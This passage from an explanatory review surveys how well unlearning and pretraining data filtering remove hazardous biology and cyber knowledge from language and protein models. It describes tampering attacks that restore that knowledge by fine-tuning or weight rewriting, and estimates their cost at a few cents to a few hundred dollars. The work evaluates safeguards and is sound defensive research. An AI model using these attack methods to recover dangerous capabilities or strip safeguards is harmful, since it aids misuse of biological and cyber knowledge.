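where v is the variance along a direction, t is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If ten steps recover 63% of the change in one direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs 1,000 steps to recover as much.

This formula supports only a claim about how many steps an attacker needs. It doesn't show that minor directions remain "effectively unrecovered under any bounded budget", as Xiao and colleagues write, because 1,000 steps is a bounded budget. They also argue that the training signals for minor directions tend to cancel out across examples, which would make those directions hard to restore even in a very long attack.

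MCU removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues combined this add-on with three methods: RMU, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking makes the outputs of some parts of the network as different as possible from the original ones. CIR, a 2025 technique by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang, removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

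They tested the combinations with Deeb and Roger's held-out design. The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity.

| Method | Biology, before and after attack | Cybersecurity, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0% → 48.7% | 28.8% → 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% |
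| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

The last combination is a large improvement over older methods, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point. But most of the improvement comes from CIR, since MCU without CIR lowered the score after the attack by only one to four points.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack, but in cybersecurity this measure overstates MCU's contribution. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR reduced the gap from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that reduction came from a higher score before the attack, which without MCU had been worse than random guessing. The rest came from a 5.6-point drop in the score after the attack.

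The result also depends on how many dominant directions the developer removes. With two removed instead of eight, the biology score after the attack was 36.7%, which is worse than the score without MCU.

Xiao and colleagues tested one adaptive attack on the model's activations, but they say they did not test jailbreaks or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely and can bring back unlearned knowledge. They also released no trained models, so anyone who wants to run the same search of step sizes on the best combination will first have to train it. Rosati and colleagues had left CIR out of their relearning test because it had no public model.

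## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training

Rosati and colleagues compared ten defences against relearning, and the model that resisted longest was one whose developers had filtered hazardous text out of its training data instead of using unlearning. It should therefore have had little hazardous knowledge to recover. But a model can still learn the filtered material later, so filtering helps against an attacker only if that learning is slow or expensive.

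### Why matching the right outputs is not enough

Under the strict standard for unlearning, an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained without the forget data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that meets this standard in its outputs also resists relearning.

Researchers trained a small language model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. Judging by its outputs, the first model no longer knew any Korean. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same oracle.

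Lee and colleagues then attacked all three models by fine-tuning them on Korean for 500 steps. The first model regained the language quickly, while the third learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. They got the same result when the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

The first and third models behaved alike before the attack, so the difference must have come from what the first model's weights had kept from its original training. That model also had a perfect example to copy, which real unlearning methods lack, so a developer who only adjusts a finished model's outputs is unlikely to do better. The alternative is to start from weights that never held the knowledge, either by leaving the text out of the original training or by training a fresh model afterwards.

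### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford left hazardous text out of the training data. They suspected that earlier defences had failed partly because researchers applied them after training, when it is hard to change a model's knowledge deeply.

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. They used a language model to list the key terms in the 24,453 documents of the WMDP biology forget set. The first stage searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two, which is about 92% of them. The second stage uses a classifier, a smaller language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to determine which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation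 used to train a model.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they dropped every document flagged by the list of terms alone. This removed about 8% of documents from the main training phase and 9% from a shorter final phase, which concentrates on specialised and high-quality text. For the "weak filter" model, they added the classifier in the final phase, which roughly halved the share removed there. The strong filter is therefore cruder and discards a good deal of harmless biology along with the hazardous kind.

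Training models from scratch is expensive, but it gives a cleaner comparison than most unlearning studies because the models differ mainly in their training documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to revise the test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, far above guessing. Some of the scores in the 30s and 40s in other studies may therefore reflect such shortcuts. O'Brien's team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test from 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

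On the second test, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing would. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to drop.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which trains it until its activations on hazardous text point at right angles to the original ones. They also tried a version that trains against simulated interference with the activations. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the second test. Filtering therefore has no clear advantage if the developer controls access to the model.

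When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as RMU had after fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. The filtered models' hazardous-knowledge scores did not change. This is good evidence that the filtered models hold little hidden knowledge of the subject. It also means that a hospital could fine-tune such a model on ordinary text without accidentally restoring hazardous knowledge.

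In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues reported a related experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, while the models kept their useful abilities. Filtering can evidently reduce such knowledge, but it did not come close to eliminating it.

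### Ten thousand steps and 300 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues included a fine-tuning budget in their claim from the start, whereas TAR's developers had to add a realistic one later. In the abstract, they report that their models show "substantial resistance" to fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which they describe as more than ten times what existing methods applied after training can withstand.

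The budget comes from four fine-tuning runs, each making two passes through the WMDP biology forget set. Two runs updated all the model's weights, and two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the technique that had defeated TAR. O'Brien and colleagues found no earlier study that had attacked comparable models with as many steps or as many different examples. They left TAR out of their experiments because it was costly and delicate to train and had done badly in other researchers' tests, so their direct comparison is with circuit breaking.

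"Substantial resistance" does not specify how much knowledge an attacker may regain before the safeguard counts as broken, so other researchers have read the 10,000-step figure differently. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 steps as the most it takes to recover the lost performance. On this reading, the figure measures how much fine-tuning an attack needs to succeed instead of how much the safeguard can withstand.

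O'Brien and colleagues wrote that the fine-tuning budget "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computation would cost under $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text on truly dangerous subjects to be much harder to obtain, but they did not test how the text's quality affects an attack.

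The publicity was worded less carefully. In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments don't support that, since they tested only training attempts within the budget. A model that has learned general biology also has a considerable basis for learning more. The Center for AI Safety had likewise used its strongest wording about RMU in an announcement.

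The paper also reports that a filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract first. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination of defenses worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may add little. That argument is less persuasive for someone who needs help understanding the paper.

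The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by having a language model rewrite the forget set with errors and mixing the result into the final training phase. But this often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Feng and colleagues had found such an effect in tests of unlearning.

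Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this is because a fact in virology comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. If that is correct, filtering can't replace the refusal training that keeps a model from helping with harmful requests in general.

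Finally, their models are weaker than other open-weight models of the same size because they stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard biology questions. They also did not train the models to follow instructions. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from what remains, or might need longer to relearn it.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

Filtering has to happen before training, so it is little help to a developer who already has a finished model. Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy based on their third model, which had started from random weights. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model to imitate the unlearned one's outputs. This second step is called distillation, and many developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

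The new model learns to reproduce the unlearned model's predictions on ordinary training text. Some of that text may be hazardous, but the unlearned model's predictions on it are uninformative, so the new model should learn little from them. The developer therefore needs to label only enough hazardous text for the first unlearning step, which was less than 0.01% of the training data in the experiments, whereas filtering requires a person or classifier to judge all of the training data.

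Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. Each distilled model relearned the forgotten subject more slowly than the unlearned model it copied, and sometimes nearly as slowly as the oracle. The results depended on how well the initial unlearning worked. On arithmetic, RMU left only 62% accuracy on the problems the model was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. The distilled version of the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

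Training a whole new model costs a great deal, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The developer damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets the fraction of each original weight that the developer removes, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 0.6 each weight keeps 40% of its value, and at α = 1 only noise remains. More damage destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer.

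Lee and colleagues measured what this buys with the ratio

robustness = (UNDO − unlearning alone) ÷ (filtering − unlearning alone)

where each term is the model's performance on the forgotten subject after the relearning attack. Suppose an attack brings an unlearned model back to 80%, a filtered model to 20% and an UNDO model to 35% (invented figures). The ratio is (35 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80), or 0.75, so UNDO has gained three quarters of the benefit of filtering.

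In the Korean experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with the computation used. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched perfect filtering while using 60–80% of the computation needed to train from scratch. This saves computation only for a developer who has already trained the model. A developer who planned ahead could filter the data before the first training run with a small fraction of that extra computation.

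UNDO did less well in the more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and attacked the model in seven ways using the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. They may be right, but the claim that UNDO matches filtering rests on very small models, simple subjects and attacks of at most 500 steps.

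Lee and colleagues describe the method as "robust capability removal". Their experiments compare how fast models relearn the removed knowledge. By that measure, a removal method can at best make a model relearn as slowly as a model that never had the knowledge would learn it. That speed depends on the subject, the model and the attack.

### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

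Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker will not necessarily need a long time to restore knowledge that a model lacks. Many arguments for filtering and for thorough unlearning assume otherwise.

They define recovery time for a particular attack, which includes the data, the weights the attacker trains and the rule for changing them:

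recovery time = the smallest number of updates t after which the expected error on the attacker's data is at most ε

Here ε is the error at which the attack counts as a success. If the error never falls to ε, the recovery time is infinite. A certificate is a lower limit on recovery time that a developer can calculate from some property of the released model. Rosati and colleagues examine mutual information as that property, which Deeb and Roger used to define complete removal.

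The first part of the proof draws on the group's earlier work on convergence-rate control, in which rewriting a model's weights changed how fast it could be fine-tuned without changing its outputs. Such rewriting neither adds nor removes information. A certificate that depends only on information must therefore give the same limit for every rewritten version, and that limit must hold for the version that can be fine-tuned fastest.

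How fast can the fastest version be? Rosati and colleagues answer with a model that has a single weight, a. Its input x is either 1 or −1, its output is a·x, and the hazardous task is to output x itself. The developer has kept all examples of the task out of training and releases the model with a = 0. It outputs zero for every input, so neither the weight nor the output holds any information about the correct answer. The attacker's error is

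½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves the weight from 0 to 1, and the error drops to zero. The model contained no information about the task and mastered it in a single update, so no certificate based on information alone can promise more than one.

Real fine-tuning is never this easy, but the example shows that the measure leaves out how close a model already is to doing the task. The input contained everything the task required, and the model needed only one small adjustment to use it. A language model that understands general biology well could similarly need only a small adjustment to produce a hazardous fact it has never seen.

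A model can also retain information that takes a long time to recover through fine-tuning. Suppose a one-weight model learns from a single example whether a hidden label is 1 or −1, then trains on 50 harmless examples that each pull the weight 10% closer to zero. If the first example moved the weight to 0.1 or −0.1, it ends at about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The model behaves almost as if it had never seen the label, but anyone can still read the label from the sign of the weight. Moving the example to the end of training leaves the information unchanged but shortens recovery, because fine-tuning starts with the weight closer to its target.

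The proof therefore separates the claim that a model lacks some knowledge from the claim that attackers would need a lot of training to restore it. A developer could be right about the first and still be wrong to infer the second. Deeb and Roger test only whether the knowledge is there, because they withhold the tested facts from the attacker. Rosati and colleagues let the attacker train on the task itself and count the updates needed, whether the model is remembering or learning for the first time.

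Their experiment on BERT-Tiny, the very small model that Henderson and colleagues had used, shows how much general training can help a model learn a task. A version trained to recognise news categories took about 252 updates to recover two that they had scrubbed from it. A version never trained on the news categories took only 75 updates to learn them, while a randomly initialised model had not learned them after 1,000. The comparison between the first two isn't quite fair, because the scrubbed model was far better at the categories it was supposed to keep. In the one run they compared, rewriting the scrubbed model's weights without changing its outputs cut recovery from 280 updates to 25.

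### A challenge to the Deep Ignorance result

Rosati and colleagues then applied the same idea to the released Deep Ignorance models. They rewrote the strongly filtered model to make fine-tuning faster and the unfiltered model to make it slower, without changing either model's outputs. They fine-tuned each version for 293 updates on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 others. The figures are averages over three random seeds, except in the last column, which gives the median.

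| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rewriting the filtered model closed a gap of more than ten points. On the held-out questions, the rewritten unfiltered model, whose training data included all the hazardous text, also did worse than the filtered model as released. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the tamper resistance of the Deep Ignorance models is "simply" an artefact of how the developers happened to represent the weights.

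The evidence for that conclusion is thin. On the held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. A score on 100 questions is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the difference could be real or due to chance. The three seeds changed only the order of the training questions.

The comparison is also uneven because the group tried to speed up only the filtered model. By their own argument, a safeguard is only as strong as its fastest version, so the fair comparison is between the fastest filtered model and the fastest unfiltered one. If the same kind of rewriting also sped up the unfiltered model, filtering would regain some of its advantage.

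The experiment also used a different attack from the one behind the original claim. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of scientific text, whereas Rosati and colleagues used fewer than 1,200 exam questions. Questions teach a model how the exam works as well as biology, and O'Brien and colleagues had removed many WMDP questions from their tests because models can exploit such patterns. The new result shows that filtering gives little protection against this short attack on this test, but not how many tokens of text an attacker would need after rewriting the model.

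O'Brien and colleagues allowed for such a challenge in their original paper, writing that other attacks would probably extract more than theirs did. Rosati and colleagues are also more moderate in their closing discussion. They call their result a limit on what missing information can certify, and accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attack. On that reading, the two groups disagree less than the introduction suggests. Both treat the number of steps as a test result, and Rosati and colleagues give a reason to include rewritten models in the test.

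### Filtering viral proteins

Filtering has become the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict the shape of proteins and the effects of mutations. Developers often release the models' weights, and they leave sequences from some viruses out of the training data in case the models help someone design a dangerous virus. The AI company Scale, which worked with several universities on a set of tests called BioRiskEval, warned that harmful knowledge may persist in these models despite the filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

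Maiwald and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well such filtering works and how long it lasts. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of the existing ESM-2 family. They trained some models on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins. The strictest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out only 4.8% of the data.

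Filtering made the models worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins but hardly changed their error on other proteins. It also made them worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though the difference was clear only in the two largest models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral mutations, but 99% as much on the rest. This eases a worry that larger models would work out the missing material from related data.

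The decline varied widely between virus families, however. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the lost ability to fill in viral proteins. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions had worsened. Some other families showed almost no decline. A filter can therefore look effective on average but barely reduce a model's ability with the particular virus that worries a developer.

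An attack that fine-tuned the models on the missing families restored the lost performance at every size within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in the original training. The largest model needed the most computation, which cost less than $80. It lost a little accuracy on non-viral proteins, but far less than it gained on viral ones. Maiwald and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on measurements of non-viral proteins partly restored the ability to predict viral mutations. The Deep Ignorance models had not recovered under harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, but those articles are much further from virology than non-viral proteins are from viral ones.

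Maiwald and colleagues call the filter "moderately effective" and "not durable" against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. That data is easy to get because public databases hold most of the sequences. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that getting suitable data would be an attacker's main obstacle, but for protein models it currently isn't. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves.

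Recovery did take more computation as models grew, because larger models needed more tokens and more computation for each token. If that trend continued, it could become a serious obstacle to recovery in much larger models. But Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested only one kind of fine-tuning, so an attack that needs less computation may exist. Their tests also measure general skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

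### Suppressing knowledge throughout pretraining

Filtering does not directly train a model how to behave on the missing subject, and the model may still learn something about it from the remaining documents. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore combined filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. They trained language models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

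They first ranked a collection of educational web pages by medical content and removed the top 20%, measured in tokens. Training then proceeded normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps they inserted one step in the opposite direction, using the most strongly medical of the removed pages. In simplified form, that step is

new θ = θ + c·η·∇L(θ)

where L is the error on the medical text, η is the step size, as before, and c sets the strength of the suppression. This is gradient ascent, which wrecked finished models in the tests by Ataee and Triantafillou. Here, ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and can repair the damage to other subjects.

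To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical research articles from the database PubMed. They counted the tokens it took to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size does before any fine-tuning. For each model they used the fastest attack they had found:

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
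|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression made the attacker use about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. RMU added little at any size, although Glarou and Jaggi gave it the same amount of medical text. They also tested a finer filter that hides individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole pages. Against this filter, the attacker needed 0.23 million tokens at the largest size, far fewer than against suppression.

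Performance on general text barely changed, but it fell somewhat on biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. The advantage on medical exam questions was also smaller than the table suggests. By the end of the longest attacks, the suppressed models did no worse on these questions than the models trained with the finer filter. The early difference in predicting PubMed articles may partly reflect how medical papers are written.

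A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi again showed that a score taken before an attack can reveal little about how hard the knowledge is to restore. The software that adjusts the weights keeps a running record of earlier steps. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the smallest model's error on PubMed rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each had its own. The model with the shared record seemed to know far less, but restoring the knowledge took no more fine-tuning, and its grasp of biology was ruined. The main experiments used separate records.

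Starting suppression later in training generally made the suppressed knowledge harder to restore, but in the 521-million-weight model it also did more damage to knowledge of biology. Starting earlier kept about 85% of the later start's resistance to restoration in that model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest as a possible explanation that larger models may separate medicine from neighbouring subjects sooner, which would allow more precise suppression from the beginning.

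The 20-fold gain that Glarou and Jaggi found cannot simply be applied to the Deep Ignorance result. In their experiments, filtering alone withstood about 0.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues reported, because the two groups used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery. It is also unclear whether the gain would continue in larger models or carry over to hazardous biology. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and they changed the suppression strength at the largest size to limit the damage to general ability.

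The researchers say they aim to make the unwanted subject harder to learn while preserving useful abilities. They do not claim that the safeguard stops an attacker. Every model in the experiment reached the unfiltered model's score during the attack. The most resistant one needed 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its original training text.

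## What it costs an attacker to restore the knowledge

Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance in tokens, Rosati and colleagues in fine-tuning steps, and Maiwald and colleagues in dollars. Any of these figures can support a claim that a safeguard makes an attack more expensive, but it takes some arithmetic to tell whether the extra expense is half a cent or a million dollars.

### Why a count of steps means little

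Each step of fine-tuning processes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights once. A batch may contain a single example or thousands, so two attacks of 1,000 steps can use very different amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their filtered models on about 4.2 million tokens per step, but their attacks used only about 33,000 tokens per step. A 10,000-step attack therefore processed less text than 80 steps of pretraining.

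Comparing studies by step count has the same problem, because their batch sizes differ. O'Brien and colleagues listed the most steps and the largest batch used in earlier studies. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked TAR for up to 500 steps, with up to 128 examples per batch. O'Brien's team ran 20 times as many steps but used 16 examples per batch, so their attack may have processed only 2.5 times as many examples. Łucki and colleagues ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, while Qi and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps with up to 64, so the attack with fewer steps may have processed more examples. These comparisons are rough, because examples differ in length and a study's longest attack may not have used its largest batch.

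Counting tokens takes care of the batch size but still ignores the size of the model, and each token takes more work in a larger one. The usual estimate of the work is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, fine-tuning takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how the weights should change. The same attack therefore takes ten times as much computation on a model with 70 billion weights as on one with 7 billion.

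### Pricing the attack on a filtered model

The filtered models have 6.9 billion weights, and the attacks on them used about 300 million tokens:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, can in theory do 989 trillion of these operations a second. O'Brien and colleagues averaged 558 trillion during pretraining. An attacker with a less carefully tuned set-up might reach 400 trillion. At that speed, the attack would take about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours, on one chip.

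The cloud company Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 from 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that rate, the attack costs about $39. It would have cost about $17 in January, when the typical rate was just under $2 an hour, and about $26 in August, when it was close to $3, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in the Russian news report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices for the H200, a newer chip, rose 160% during 2026. Even at ten times the Nebius rate, the attack would cost about $390, which most people with a job could afford.

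O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s. If that is the time for each run, each run used 34 chip-hours, almost four times the estimate above. At Nebius's new H200 rate of $5.40 per chip-hour, a run would cost about $184.

Pretraining one of these models took about 15,632 H100 hours, which would cost about $70,000 at the same $4.50 an hour, or about 1,800 times as much as the attack. (O'Brien's team had a $476,000 computing contract, but it covered all their pretraining runs.) The $70,000 is also the most any safeguard could add to an attacker's computing bill for this model, because the attacker could train an unfiltered version from scratch for that money. Henderson and colleagues included this limit in their 2022 definition of task blocking.

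Here is the same attack in the units that researchers use:

| Unit | Attack on the filtered model | What else affects the number |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | Batch size and length of the examples |
| Tokens | about 300 million | How often the attacker reuses the same text |
| Computation | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Size of the model |
| Money | about $39 | Rental prices and efficient use of the chip |
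| Share of pretraining | about 0.05% | How long the developer trained the model |
| Data | 24,453 documents, used twice | Quality and relevance of the documents |
| Skill | no agreed unit | Available software and advice |

Measuring an attack as a share of pretraining can mislead in either direction. If O'Brien's team had pretrained on ten times as much text, the same attack would have been only 0.005% of pretraining, but the attacker would still have paid $39. Developers of leading models train on far more text than this, so a tiny percentage may reflect the developer's spending more than the weakness of the safeguard.

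Larger models cost more to attack. Fine-tuning a model with 690 billion weights on the same 300 million tokens would cost about $3,900, and the attacker would need many chips at once because the weights wouldn't fit on one. That might deter a hobbyist, but $3,900 is a small sum for a criminal group or a company. The estimate would be too low if larger models needed more tokens, as the larger protein models that Maiwald and colleagues attacked did.

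The $39 covers the whole budget in the developers' claim, which is as far as they tested, but they describe their models as still substantially resistant at that point. A full recovery by the same method might therefore cost more.

### Failed runs, skill and data

The estimate covers one successful run, but an attacker doesn't know the right settings in advance and may have to try many. Forty full-length runs would cost about $1,600, though a sensible attacker would spend less by starting with short runs and abandoning any that were going badly. At that scale, a skilled person's time may well cost more than the computing.

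The skill an attacker needs is hard to quantify, and attackers need less of it once somebody turns the method into software. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago says that removing safety features may once have taken a more informed and persistent person, but that "nowadays it's much easier for the average person". He was talking about removing refusals, and fine-tuning a model on hundreds of millions of tokens of virology still takes more knowledge, if only to recognise whether the answers are right.

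Data could be the largest expense. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert time, on a good collection. That would be hundreds of times the computing bill. The comparison with WMDP probably overstates the attacker's cost, since part of the $200,000 paid for thousands of expert-written exam questions, and an attacker needs only text. The WMDP biology texts are published research papers. But the benchmark omits the most dangerous material by design, and that material would be harder to find and check.

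The data an attacker needs also depends on the safeguard. An attacker has to supply the missing knowledge only if the model never had it, which can be the case when the training data was filtered. If an unlearning method leaves the knowledge in the weights, the attacker needs little more than a short fine-tuning run. With RMU, fine-tuning on ten texts about unrelated subjects restored most of the knowledge.

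### Why measured costs are upper bounds

Testers can't try every attack, so the cost of one that succeeds is only an upper bound on the cost of the cheapest. If they succeed for $39, somebody else may later succeed for $4. If all their attacks fail, they still haven't shown that a successful attack must cost more than they spent, because ten attacks can fail at $39 each and an eleventh can work for $1.

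Apart from changes in the price of computing, the lowest known cost of an attack can only fall. For TAR, the number of fine-tuning steps needed to restore the knowledge fell from thousands to hundreds in its developers' own papers, and Rosati and colleagues later needed 66. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues that found the same pattern across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack the defences, the best resist only several hundred.

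### Undoing unlearning in a single step

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how little effort it takes to undo unlearning, and did so more widely than earlier studies. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions from each method, ranging from lightly to heavily unlearned. With the public TAR model, that made 65 models. They attacked each one in 11 ways, five of which changed only the prompt and six of which changed the model's weights or activations.

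To choose the best version from each method, they calculated a score that penalises damage to the rest of the model:

unlearning score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original biology score − 25%)

A perfect method scores 1, and the original model scores 0. Half of the general ability score comes from a conversation test and half from two exams. Circuit breaking lowered the biology score by 44 points and general ability by 1, so it scored (44 − 1) ÷ 45, or 0.96. TAR lowered the biology score by 42 points but general ability by 38, so it scored 0.09.

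These are the results for six of the eight methods. ELM trains a model to write as though it knew nothing about the subject.

| Method | Biology score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
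| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 points of protection under tampering. TAR lost less, but its model scored only 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, which made it barely usable. Che and colleagues also trained their own versions of TAR with fewer and shorter simulated attacks than the original, so their comparison does not fully test the method.

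Their smallest attack, a single fine-tuning step on 64 short passages from general biology papers, raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. By the formula above, that step takes about four seconds on an H100 and costs half a cent. The passages came from the retain set, so one step on them could hardly have taught the model a quarter of the answers. The claim that an attacker must spend more because of the safeguard is true for these methods, but the extra amount is negligible.

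Che and colleagues say in summary that fine-tuning can undo unlearning within 16 steps. Their appendix lists attacks of up to 50 steps and 400 examples, so the 16-step limit may not apply to every score in the table. The difference in cost is trivial, since even the longest of these attacks would cost a few cents.

Tampering also took less computation than searching for a prompt. The automated prompt searches ran the model hundreds or thousands of times and usually recovered less. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 of them, it did at least as well as a further attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. If developers of a closed model fine-tune it themselves and fail to recover the knowledge, a customer will probably fail to recover it with a prompt.

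All 65 models derive from the same one with eight billion weights, so other models may behave differently.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Most tests use attack settings that the researchers picked by hand. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues used a program to search for good ones. They attacked 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights in nine ways each, with 40 trials per attack. They tested refusals and did not measure unlearned knowledge. An automated judge scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the reply complied and how specific and convincing it was.

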